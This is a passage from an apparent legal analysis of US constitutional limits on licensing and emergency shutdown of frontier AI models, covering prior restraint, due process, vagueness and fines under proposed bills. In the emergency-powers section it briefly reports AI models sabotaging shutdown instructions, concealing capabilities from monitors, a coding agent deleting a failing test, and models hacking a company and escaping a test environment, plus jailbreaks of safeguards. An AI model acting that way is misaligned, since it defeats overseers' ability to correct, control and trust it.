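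A court might save the statute by reading a deadline into it. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court interpreted a customs law to require that officials who seized obscene imports go to court within 14 days and that the case end within another 60. But Congress should not count on this, because judges have little basis for deciding how long it takes to test a frontier model. Recent practice suggests a limit of several weeks is realistic. The government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch less than two weeks after its limited release, although OpenAI had shown officials the model's capabilities beforehand, according to an announcement that the Center for American Progress reproduces.

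A licensing law also needs to specify what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. Automatic approval would satisfy the First Amendment, but it could put a dangerous model on the market because the regulator was short of staff. A better solution, which *Freedman* allows, is to require the regulator to either approve the model by the deadline or ask a judge for a short extension of the ban.

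Congress has more freedom over the burden of proof. The lead opinion in *FW/PBS* let Dallas require a rejected business to bring the lawsuit, partly because a business that needs a license to operate has a strong incentive to sue. A frontier developer has an even stronger one. But a regulator that refused to license a model because of its answers would come closer to judging particular films, which Dallas did not do. The government would then have to prove its case in court.

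Mark and Scher want developers to demonstrate that their models are safe, but they also say a license needs safeguards, including a requirement that the government justify any refusal. A statute could do both by requiring the developer to run the tests and hand over the results, and requiring the government to prove to a judge that those results justify keeping the model off the market.

The standard for approval may be as important as the deadline. A regulator allowed to block any "unsafe" model would have power like the Lakewood mayor's unless the statute defined "unsafe." A judge could check a refusal based on a named capability, measured by a published test. Court review is the easiest requirement to meet. In *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004), the Supreme Court accepted ordinary state court procedures for a business license with neutral criteria. If the regulator judges the content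 of a model's answers, the statute should also set a deadline for the court to rule.

A refusal that fails strict scrutiny would be unconstitutional even if the licensing procedure were sound. Mark and Scher suggest modeling the tests on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety frameworks, to show that the government is targeting recognized dangers. They cite *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), in which the Court upheld a limit on fundraising by judicial candidates and said that a speech restriction need not be perfectly tailored. The frameworks would be useful evidence about which risks matter, but they would not show that a complete ban on release was necessary.

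A developer could ignore the approval requirement, as Freedman did, and argue in its defense that the law was invalid. Few would try this under a law like Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 Senate bill, which would set a fine of at least $1 million for each day of unlawful deployment. A company that kept its system deployed through two years of litigation and then lost would owe at least $730 million.

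### Classifying AI research

Controls on publishing research raise a separate problem, because a scientific paper is speech even if courts decide that a model is not. Mark and Scher examine a system based on the Atomic Energy Act, in which agencies could classify dangerous AI research even if private scientists had done it. Anyone who published it would face penalties similar to those for disclosing other classified information. They call this a classic prior restraint, which the government can rarely justify, and consider release licensing a milder, administrative kind. The project's web page, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark 2025), presents the analysis as a starting point for future work.

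The distinction is doctrinally weak. The English system that gave prior restraints their bad reputation was a licensing system. *Alexander v. United States* (1993), which Mark and Scher cite for their definition of a classic prior restraint, covers both administrative and judicial orders. In *Freedman*, the Court applied the same heavy presumption to a film license that it later applied to the Pentagon Papers injunction. The *Bernstein* panel also ruled on a license requirement.

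The two categories also overlap in practice. Under the system Mark and Scher describe, researchers could publish once the government declassified their findings, which is a form of approval. A release license requirement also becomes a ban if the regulator never grants the license. The so-called classic restraint protects speakers better in one respect, since a judge had examined Morland's actual article before the longer injunction took effect.

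Mark and Scher are still right that controls on research would be harder to defend than a release license. A research paper communicates ideas between people, and an official would classify it because of those ideas. Most tests of a model's abilities depend much less on what anyone has said.

A general power to classify AI research would therefore probably fail. Stewart's test requires immediate damage, but a paper on more efficient training does no harm until someone spends months and a lot of money using it. The government would have a stronger case against publishing a method for removing the safeguards from a powerful model whose weights were already public, because a reader could use it the same day. Even then, a restraint might not keep the method secret, because an independent researcher could discover it, as Hansen did with the design of the hydrogen bomb.

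Enforcement would also be awkward. Mark and Scher point out that prosecutors often avoid trials over leaked secrets because the evidence may reveal more secrets. Classifying information does not by itself stop a newspaper from publishing it. The Pentagon Papers were already classified when the *Times* obtained them, and the government still had to ask a court for an injunction.

Voluntary secrecy avoids the constitutional problem, and it has worked before. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and some of his colleagues withheld papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One of the papers reported that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists concluded from a faulty measurement that it would not, and relied on heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity.

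The government can also obtain secrecy by contract. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a former CIA officer published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review he had agreed to when he joined the agency. The Supreme Court let the government take his profits, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. A federal AI agency could ask for a similar promise from researchers who want access to its classified tests, but the promise would not bind anyone who discovered the same information without that access.

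## Due process when a license is refused or revoked

A developer with no First Amendment claim can still demand a fair procedure. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from depriving any person, including a company, of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". Mark and Scher discuss due process under the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds only the states. Courts apply much the same tests under both amendments, so the error changes little, but a complaint against the Commerce Department would have to cite the Fifth.

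Courts first ask whether the government has taken away a protected interest in liberty or property. If it has, they then ask what procedure the government owed. A developer can therefore lose for lack of a protected interest before a judge considers how the agency treated it.

### Who has a protected interest

In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a person has a property interest in a government benefit only if they have "a legitimate claim of entitlement" to it. A Wisconsin state university had declined to rehire David Roth, a teacher on a one-year contract, without saying why. The Court held that the university owed him neither a reason nor a hearing, because he had only a hope of being rehired. In *Perry v. Sindermann*, decided the same day, a Texas college teacher had also worked on one-year contracts, but his college's faculty guide told teachers to feel that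 they had permanent tenure as long as their work was satisfactory. The Court therefore gave him a chance to prove an entitlement.

A developer that already holds a license has a much stronger claim to a hearing than Roth did. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia suspended the driver's license of Paul Bell, a clergyman who drove between rural communities, after a child rode her bicycle into the side of his car. Bell had no insurance and had not posted money to cover a possible judgment. The state refused to consider his evidence that he was not to blame. The Supreme Court ruled for Bell because a license, once issued, may become essential to earning a living. Before suspending his license, Georgia had to hold a hearing on whether he was reasonably likely to be liable.

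Mark and Scher infer from *Bell* that an AI company may have a right to a hearing on its level of fault before it loses a license. That follows only if the statute makes fault relevant, as Georgia's did. The Court said that Georgia could have required all drivers to carry insurance, regardless of fault. If an AI statute let the regulator revoke a license whenever a model proved too dangerous, the hearing would have to address whether the model was too dangerous, and the developer could lose its license even if it had been diligent.

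First-time applicants are in a weaker position. The Supreme Court has never held that someone who has only applied for a benefit has a property interest in it, though several federal appeals courts have recognized such an interest where the law requires officials to approve everyone who qualifies. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Court said there is no entitlement if officials "may grant or deny it in their discretion". A statute saying that the Secretary "shall" license any model that passes certain tests would therefore help an applicant, but one saying that the Secretary "may" license a model he considers safe would not.

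A sponsor who wanted to avoid hearings might prefer a statute saying the agency "may" issue a license, but that much discretion would expose the statute to a nondelegation challenge and, if the license affects speech, a prior-restraint challenge. Standards clear enough to survive those challenges would probably also give qualified applicants an entitlement to a license.

An applicant can also claim a liberty interest in pursuing an occupation. In *Willner v. Committee on Character and Fitness* (1963), the Court held that New York could not keep a man who had passed the bar exam out of the legal profession without letting him confront his accusers. *Willner* would be more useful to an engineer facing the ten-year ban in the Ban Superintelligence Act than to a company refused a license for one model, because that refusal does not shut the company out of the industry.

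Mark and Scher advise Congress to state exactly when a developer's entitlement begins. They doubt that courts would recognize one before a model exists, but they warn that early spending could create an expectation, and they suggest setting certification standards as early as a model's planning stage. Under *Roth*, spending alone should not be enough, since spending $1 billion in the hope of getting a license does not entitle a company to one. The government runs a greater risk of creating an entitlement if its approval of a training run seems to promise approval of the resulting model.

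In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961), the Supreme Court let the Atomic Energy Commission permit construction of a reactor in Michigan before finding that it would be safe to operate. The company built at its own risk, and the commission remained free to refuse an operating license. An AI statute with separate permits for training and release should likewise state that developers train models at their own risk and that the agency may still refuse a release permit.

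### Models already on the market

A company already selling a model when licensing begins could not demand a hearing on whether Congress should require licenses. In *Bi-Metallic v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could raise the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 percent without giving each owner a hearing, because the increase affected everyone. The company would have a stronger claim to a hearing if its own model were refused a license, because the refusal would end an existing business.

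The best precedent for the company is the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014). Ralls, an American corporation with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that were developing a wind farm in Oregon, near a naval installation. It did so without first seeking approval from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks. President Obama then ordered it to sell. The government argued that Ralls had knowingly taken the risk of a forced sale. The court rejected that argument because Ralls fully owned the projects under state law, and the government could not evade due process by announcing in advance that it might take property away later.

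A developer could likewise point to its ownership of the weights and its contracts with customers. The government would reply that a refusal leaves the developer owning its model, whereas Ralls had to give up its property. That distinction is reasonable for an unreleased model the company can still use internally, but weaker for a hosted service whose value depends on its customers. Mondaq's *US government produces unclassified documents in litigation* notes that Ralls had completed its purchase before CFIUS learned of it, unlike most companies under review. Most applicants for a release license would resemble those other companies, because they would have a finished model but no sales to lose.

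Congress could avoid many of these disputes by letting existing models stay on the market while the agency considers their first applications.

### The *Mathews* balancing test

Once a developer shows a protected interest, the amount of procedure depends on *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing medical reports. He argued that it owed him a full hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

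- the importance of the private interest
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and burden of those safeguards

Eldridge lost. He could see the file and answer in writing before the payments stopped, and he could have a full hearing afterwards. The key evidence came from doctors' written reports, so the Court thought live testimony would add fairly little. If he won at the later hearing, he would receive the missed payments.

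Mark and Scher write that a hearing after a license ends is insufficient unless the government's interest is exceptionally strong. This is too strict as a general rule, since the full hearing in Eldridge came after the benefits ended. The government usually has to give some notice and some chance to respond before it ends a license, but a written exchange may be enough.

### Refusing a $1 billion model on classified evidence

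Suppose a statute says that the Secretary shall license any model that does not substantially help people attack critical infrastructure. A developer spends $1 billion training a model, and the Secretary refuses a license because it failed a classified hacking test. Such a test is plausible, because Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would have the Energy Department run evaluations, some of them classified, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

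The private interest is large, and future sales are a better measure of it than the $1 billion, which the developer has spent whatever the Secretary decides. If the model would earn $150 million a month until a better one replaced it a year later, a six-month dispute would cost the developer $900 million. Eldridge could have recovered his lost payments, but a developer that proved the refusal wrong would generally have no claim against the government for lost profits. However, courts give less weight to a corporation's revenue than to a family's welfare payments.

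The risk that a refusal is mistaken depends on how accurate the test is and how many of the models are dangerous. Suppose developers seek licenses for 200 models, 10 of which are dangerous enough to refuse, and the test fails 90 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the others. It would fail 9 dangerous models and 19 acceptable ones, so about two-thirds of the refusals would be wrong, even though the test classifies 90 percent of the models correctly.

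If a second evaluator retested those 28 models with equally accurate methods and made unrelated mistakes, about 8 dangerous models and 2 acceptable ones would fail again. The share of refusals that were wrong would fall to about one-fifth, but the retest would sometimes clear a dangerous model. This gives a judge a reason to value a retest, although two evaluators who used similar prompts would probably make some of the same mistakes.

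Letting the developer respond could also prevent errors. The developer might point out that the evaluators gave the model hacking tools that customers would not have, or that weaker models already on the market can do the same tasks. Anthropic, for example, said that weaker models could also find the flaws that Fable found in June. A developer cannot make these points if the agency tells it only that the model failed.

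The government has a strong interest in preventing attacks and in keeping its test secret. A published test could teach attackers new methods, and developers could train a model to pass it without making the model safer. But the government has little need to hurry, because the model is not yet on the market. It could take a month to hear the developer's answer without exposing the public to the model. Timing is a harder problem for an emergency order against a model already in use, because the public would remain exposed during any delay.

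Under *Ralls*, the developer should receive notice, the unclassified evidence behind the decision and a chance to rebut it. But, as the law firm Morgan Lewis pointed out, *Ralls* does not require the government to hand over classified information. In a 2010 case about a group that the State Department had designated as terrorist, the court that decided *Ralls* said it had never decided whether the government could rely on secret evidence as the essential basis for such a decision. A refusal based entirely on a classified test would raise that unsettled question.

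Developers in California could cite the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012). The Treasury had frozen an Oregon charity's assets, partly on secret evidence. The court held that the Treasury should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the material, but it found the error harmless. Either measure would work well for an AI laboratory. A summary could identify the dangerous capability, the tools the evaluators used and the passing score without disclosing the test prompts.

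A court would therefore probably require the agency to give the developer notice with reasons, an unclassified summary and a chance to reply in writing before a final refusal. It might also require a retest if the developer identified a specific flaw in the first test. It would be much less likely to order a trial-style hearing or full access to the classified prompts. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act would combine government oversight with due process, and the bill's sponsors could write this procedure into it.

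A company that wins such a case may only get to see more of the government's evidence. After *Ralls*, the government handed over a large volume of unclassified evidence and withheld only parts of two documents as privileged, according to Mondaq. Ralls did not get its wind farm back, and it later settled.

Anthropic's draft bill would give developers much more procedural protection than the Constitution requires. Commerce could block a model only by petitioning a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department, Hashim reported. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Under *Mathews*, a court would weigh the government's interest in preventing that harm.

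### The APA's rule on licenses

Section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act gives license holders and applicants some rights even if they have no constitutional claim. It requires an agency to decide an application "within a reasonable time" (*Imposition of sanctions; determination of applications for licenses*, 2017). It does not say how long that is, so an AI statute should set a deadline. The agency must hold a trial-style hearing only if another law requires one.

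Before starting proceedings to suspend or revoke a license, the agency must describe the problem in writing and give the holder an "opportunity to demonstrate or achieve compliance." This requirement would suit many AI cases because a developer can often fix a deployed model. For example, when officials objected to a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter within weeks.

The agency can skip these steps if the holder acted willfully or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". A developer that hid bad test results would fit the first exception. The second could cover many AI revocations, since danger to the public would be the usual reason for revoking a license. A court should therefore ask why the particular danger left no time for a warning. If every safety problem qualified, license holders under a safety statute would rarely get a second chance. The exceptions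 apply only to section 558(c), so an agency that lawfully skips the warning must still satisfy the Fifth Amendment.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) repeats both exceptions in a regulation on nuclear materials. Its rules also let it revoke a license when new information would have justified refusing the application. An AI regulator would need the same power, because users may discover a dangerous ability months after a model passes its tests.

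Mark and Scher also recommend licenses that lapse unless the holder renews them on time, so that a developer never acquires an indefinite entitlement. Section 558(c) partly undercuts this suggestion, because a license for a continuing activity stays in force until the agency decides on renewal, provided the holder applied on time. A licensed model would therefore stay on the market for as long as the agency took to decide. Expiry dates would still force a regular review. If Congress wants licenses to end on a fixed date despite a pending application, it should say so expressly.

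Congress has exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from section 558, so a company that receives an order like the June one could not use that section to demand a warning first.

### Vague safety standards

Due process also requires laws to give fair notice of what they forbid and to limit arbitrary enforcement. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged an Illinois village's law as too vague because it required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The Supreme Court upheld the law, explaining that businesses can study the rules that affect them and ask officials for clarification. Courts demand more precision when a law carries criminal penalties or restricts speech.

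A civil licensing law that uses the phrase "unacceptable risk" would probably not be invalid just because it doesn't specify an amount of risk. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. The Court said it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. An agency that tests an actual model is closer to applying a standard to real conduct, although it must still predict what users will do.

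The state of AI testing makes it harder to give developers notice. An evaluator who uses better prompts or gives the model more time may find a dangerous ability that another evaluator missed. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, noted that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules relies on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. One purpose of the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), is to collect the empirical data that Congress would need to oversee AI.

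A license requirement partly solves the notice problem, because the developer can ask before it acts. A company that submits its model and waits does not risk a fine for misjudging the standard, though it may still face an arbitrary refusal and may not know what to build. The problem is worse when a law makes people judge the risk themselves and penalizes them if an official later disagrees.

The July FRONTIER text before the U.S. House of Representatives would put private auditors in that position. Each auditor must submit a plan describing its tests, and the Under Secretary must find every part of the plan adequate before granting a license. These requirements give the auditor clear notice. But the Under Secretary must usually revoke the license if a verified model falls short of the bill's safety standard, so an auditor that followed its approved plan exactly could lose its license over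 a danger that no known test would have found. It could also lose the license because new technology had made its methods obsolete.

Neither rule is necessarily too vague for a court to uphold, but both could make careful auditors reluctant to apply. Congress could protect auditors that followed their approved plans, unless they knew or should have known that the plans no longer worked.

Developers face daily fines under the same bill, so they too need to know which rule applies when they act. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against two broadcasters because the agency had tightened its policy after the broadcasts. An AI regulator should not fine a developer for failing a test that did not exist when the developer released its model, but it could still require changes after introducing the test.

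The regulator can give notice without publishing every test question. Applicants for a driver's license know they must show they can park and stop safely, even though they don't know the exact route of the test. An AI agency could publish the abilities it measures, the equipment it gives the model and the passing score. It could also offer a written opinion before an expensive training run begins.

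The Ban Superintelligence Act has the most serious vagueness problem of the pending proposals. Its definition of superintelligence does not specify in how many domains a system must match human performance, or whether to compare it with an average person or an expert. Because the bill carries prison terms, a court would examine those gaps much more strictly than "unacceptable risk" in a civil license.

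### Why substantive due process is a weak argument

A company might bring a substantive due process claim, arguing that no procedure, however fair, could justify stopping it from developing AI. This claim would have been promising in 1905, when *Lochner v. New York* struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract. The Supreme Court abandoned that approach in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937), which upheld a minimum wage for women. Under rational basis review, courts now uphold economic regulation that is rationally related to a legitimate purpose, and preventing catastrophic accidents is plainly such a purpose.

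To get stricter review, the company would have to show that AI development is a fundamental right. The Court often asks whether an unwritten right is "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition". Mark and Scher conclude that Americans have an interest in technological innovation but no fundamental right to it. They acknowledge that the Court has applied the historical test inconsistently. Even so, the unwritten rights it has protected mostly concern personal matters such as marriage and raising children, which have little in common with a company's wish to sell software.

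A few licensing laws fail rational basis review. In *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013), monks in Louisiana wanted to sell wooden caskets, but state law allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell them. A federal appeals court struck down the restriction because it did nothing except protect funeral homes from competition. A small AI developer could cite the case against a requirement with no safety function, such as a rule that only companies already in the market may apply. The case would not help much against a safety test that happened to favor large companies.

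A developer that the agency singled out could instead bring an equal protection claim, which the Fifth Amendment also allows. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), an Illinois village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from a homeowner before connecting her to the water supply, although it asked her neighbors for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue without belonging to any disfavored group, because she alleged that the difference was irrational. Mark and Scher think such a claim is very unlikely to succeed against an AI license decision, but advise regulators to document their reasons for treating one company differently. A developer would have the strongest claim if the agency refused its model, approved another with the same test results, and recorded no reason for the difference.

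## Emergency shutdown orders

If a dangerous model already has millions of users, a hearing before the government acts could take too long. Several proposals would let an official restrict or shut down a model immediately and hear the company's objections afterwards. The Supreme Court has allowed officials to seize spoiled poultry and mislabeled supplements and to halt unsafe mining before a hearing, but only under conditions that the AI proposals meet to different degrees.

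### The proposed powers

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model act contains the broadest emergency powers. According to *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause review by the blogger thezvi, the president could declare an emergency for up to a year over an AI-related risk to national security, and only Congress could extend it. The government could then suspend permits, seize model weights, limit access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. Ignoring an emergency order would be a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison.

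Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favors light regulation of new technology, attacked the act in *Reason* magazine. The Center's director, Green-Lowe (2024), replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that Chilson had overstated the duration of the emergency powers as six months, when they would lapse after two months without presidential approval. The two-month limit therefore seems to apply to the agency acting alone. With the president's approval, an emergency could apparently last longer than six months.

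How soon a company can contest a shutdown order matters more to it than how long the emergency lasts. Under a general moratorium, it might get no hearing, because due process does not guarantee individual hearings on a rule that applies to everyone.

The House bills with published texts would let a Cabinet secretary issue emergency orders against one developer at a time. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to cut off particular users, stop a model from answering requests or shut it down. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development and internal use as well as its deployment. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and any new model that the developer trained largely on its outputs.

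| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed incident "has occurred" | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk |
| Warning beforehand | Not required | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time |
| Review inside the department | Request within 48 hours, answer within 5 days | Request within 10 days, hearing and decision within 30 days |
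| Court review | Petition within 60 days of the order | Only after a final order, except for some constitutional claims |
| Expiry | None | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final order, renewable |
| Maximum penalty for defiance | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and 10 years in prison if willful |

The SAFE AI draft would also let the government halt a model. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promised "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to her office. If the statute uses those words, it will set a stricter test than either bill in the table.

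Anthropic's October draft bill would require the government to go to court before halting a model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington, D.C., could order a halt only over an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the company agreed to revise the draft after safety advocates objected.

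### Acting first and holding the hearing later

A company usually gets notice and some chance to respond before the government takes its property. *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908) is the classic exception. City inspectors told a warehouse to hand over 47 barrels of poultry, which they considered putrid, so they could destroy it. The warehouse refused, and the city stopped it from doing business. The warehouse argued that the poultry could safely stay in cold storage until a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled for the city, partly because the owner could sue the inspectors later and make them prove the food was unfit.

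An AI developer could not count on such a lawsuit. Congress has since given federal employees immunity from most claims of this kind, and the government is generally not liable for its officials' discretionary decisions. A company that lost $200 million to a mistaken shutdown would probably recover nothing. A developer therefore needs a prompt hearing even more than the warehouse company did.

In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the FDA seized shipments of Nutrilite, a dietary supplement, because the booklet sold with it made misleading claims, not because the product was dangerous. The Court held that the FDA needed only probable cause for the seizures, because the company would get a full hearing in the court case that followed.

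*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is closer to AI regulation. Federal inspectors had to stop work at a surface mine at once if it put the public in immediate danger or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. The operator could ask for temporary relief, was entitled to an answer within five days, and could then go to court. The Court upheld this system because the statute set fairly specific criteria for inspectors and gave operators quick review. Officials had overturned some of the inspectors' orders on appeal, which the Court took as a sign that the review worked.

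The Court did find a due process violation, however, in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979). New York suspended John Barchi, a harness-racing trainer, for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The justices agreed that an expert's test result was reliable enough to justify suspending him before a full hearing. But they objected that state law set no deadline for the hearing and then gave officials up to 30 days to decide, so a trainer could serve the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it.

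The Supreme Court unanimously accepted a longer wait in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988). Bank regulators had suspended a bank president after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements. Under the statute, a decision could take up to 90 days after he requested a hearing. The Court upheld the statute largely because the grand jury was independent of the regulators and had already found probable cause.

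These decisions let an official act before a hearing if waiting could cause serious harm, the official has a reliable basis for the finding, and the owner gets a prompt hearing afterwards. Stronger evidence at the start can justify a longer wait for that hearing. A Secretary who acted on an independent auditor's report would resemble the regulators in *Mallen*. The July FRONTIER text would require an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk to report it to the Secretary within 72 hours. But it would also let the Secretary issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination" alone, without any technical assessment.

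The Court limited its reasoning in *Ewing* to cases "where only property rights are concerned". If a court held that a chatbot's answers are protected speech, the government would have to meet a stricter rule. In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), officials in a Maryland town got a judge to ban a white supremacist group's rallies for ten days. The Supreme Court held the order invalid because the officials had made no effort to notify the group of the court hearing. An AI agency should therefore at least telephone the developer before issuing an order, even if it can allow only an hour for a reply.

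### What counts as an emergency

The two bills in the table define emergencies differently. The AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident that has already happened, whether or not any danger remains. The FRONTIER Act covers a risk of future harm, but does not clearly require the harm itself to be near.

The AI Kill Switch Act text before the U.S. House of Representatives would allow an order before anyone is hurt, because only one of its four listed incidents involves injury or damage. In the other three, a model sabotages a shutdown instruction, conceals a capability, intention or action from monitors, or enters a "loss-of-control scenario" by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This last definition is so broad that it could cover a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. The Secretary's response must be "proportionate to the nature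 and immediacy" of the incident, so a court would be unlikely to uphold a full shutdown over one deleted test. But the bill sets no time limit for acting on an incident, so an official could cite one that the company had fixed a year earlier.

The bill is also too narrow in places. Read literally, it might not have covered either the OpenAI hack or the problem that led to the June order on Anthropic's models, though the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) claims that it addresses both. The bill's $500 million revenue test uses the previous calendar year, and Fable 5, released in June 2026, had no revenue in 2025. The Secretary could argue that all Claude models are one technology, but the bill's text does not make this clear.

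The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Amazon's researchers may have been doing such testing when they got around Fable's safeguards. OpenAI's models, one of them unreleased, hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The government could argue that a model is no longer being tested once it breaks out of the test environment. The sponsors should write that rule into the bill and base coverage on a company's total AI revenue.

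The FRONTIER text lets the Secretary act before any incident. This would be essential if a company planned to publish dangerous weights the next day, since nobody can recall published weights. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or huge losses. A model with a small but material chance of helping someone start an epidemic in five years would meet the definition of imminent today, because the risk is already "present" even though the harm is not close.

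A judge might use the ordinary meaning of "imminent" to narrow the definition, but Congress should not rely on that. The mining statute in *Hodel* had a better definition. It defined an imminent danger to the public as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before anyone could correct it. An AI statute could likewise require that the harm be likely to occur before the government could hold a hearing, because that is the only reason for skipping one.

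### The Kill Switch Act's timetable

Suppose the Secretary of Homeland Security orders a company to shut down its main model at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027. The company must comply "as soon as practicable", preserve the weights and records of the model's activity, and notify users where it can. It has until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the model stays offline in the meantime. If the company uses the full 48 hours, the Secretary has until the following Monday, March 8, to answer, and not answering counts as a refusal. The company then has until April 30, 60 days after the order, to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

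A week is quick by the standards of *Barchi* and *Mallen*, but reconsideration is a minimal hearing. The company asks the official who issued the order to change it, and the bill does not entitle the company to see the evidence, question the evaluators or receive written reasons. The Secretary must report the basis for the order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline. The mining operators in *Hodel* also had a five-day timetable, but the official had to answer them. Treating silence as a refusal helps the company by making clear that it may go to court on March 8, but the judges may then have no explanation to review.

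The company may not have to wait until then. The bill does not require it to seek reconsideration first, so it could petition the D.C. Circuit on March 1 and ask for a stay, which would suspend the order during the case. The bill rules out an automatic stay when a company asks the Secretary to reconsider, but it does not stop the court from granting one. This makes the bill hard to challenge on its face. A company would have a better due process claim if it could not get a prompt ruling on disputed facts. That could happen because appeals courts normally work from the agency's record and do not hear witnesses, and the bill sets no deadline for the court either.

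If the company loses or never sues, the order has no end date. The Secretary does not have to review it or lift it once the company has fixed the problem. The company could ask the Secretary to withdraw it and sue over an unreasonable refusal, but the burden would be on the company. The July FRONTIER text is much better because it would require the Secretary to state in each order what would lead to its withdrawal, lift the order once those conditions were met, and rule on a developer's application within 14 days.

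### Fines for defying an order

A company that ignored a shutdown order for 60 days could owe up to $1.2 billion, at $20 million a day. For the smallest company the AI Kill Switch Act covers, that is nearly two and a half years of revenue from the model. Very large fines can make a right to sue worthless. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court held that Minnesota could not enforce railroad rates with penalties so heavy that no company would dare test the rates in court.

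The D.C. Circuit considered a modern version of this argument in *General Electric v. Jackson* (2010). Federal law lets the Environmental Protection Agency order a company to clean up toxic waste, and the company generally cannot challenge the order until the agency goes to court. A company that refuses risks daily fines, which were $37,500 at the time, and damages of up to three times the government's cleanup costs. General Electric argued that this pressure forced companies to obey orders they believed were wrong.

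The court ruled for the agency. A company that refused to comply would owe nothing unless a judge found that the order was valid and that the company had willfully disobeyed it without sufficient cause. Even then, the judge could reduce the fine or impose none. General Electric also pointed out that nearly all companies complied, but the court thought this might only show that most of the orders were sound.

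At the toxic-waste rate, 60 days of defiance would have cost $2.25 million in fines. The AI Kill Switch Act's maximum is more than 500 times higher, but the company can avoid it by obeying the order and petitioning the D.C. Circuit the same day. It would then owe no fine, whatever the court decides. It would lose revenue during the case, but the fines would not keep it out of court. An argument based on *Young* would therefore probably fail.

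The fines are still less fair than those in *General Electric*, because the Secretary, rather than a judge, would set them. The bill tells the Secretary to consider a company's good-faith efforts to comply, but such efforts are not the same as a good-faith belief that the order was illegal. Whether an agency may impose such fines without a jury is a separate question.

The argument from *Young* is stronger against the July FRONTIER text, even though its maximum fine is half as large, because a developer could not go to court until the Secretary issued a final order. A developer that defied a provisional order for its full 45 days could owe $450 million, and its executives could go to prison if they acted willfully. The Attorney General would have to collect the fine in court, and the judge could set a lower amount. But in *General Electric* the judge could also review the order's validity,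 which this bill seems to forbid.

If the Secretary shut down a model for 45 days and then let the provisional order lapse, there would never be a final order for a court to review, so no court could decide whether the evidence had justified the shutdown. The bill exempts constitutional claims from this delay in court review, but the exception does not clearly cover a claim that the Secretary relied on a faulty test.

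The department's hearing is fairly generous to the developer by comparison. The Secretary would have to show the developer "all information" behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. The provision has no exception for classified evidence, an omission the sponsors may not have intended. But the Secretary or someone the Secretary chooses would run the hearing. Congress could address this by letting a court review any provisional order that lasts more than 14 days.

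### Whether a shutdown is a taking

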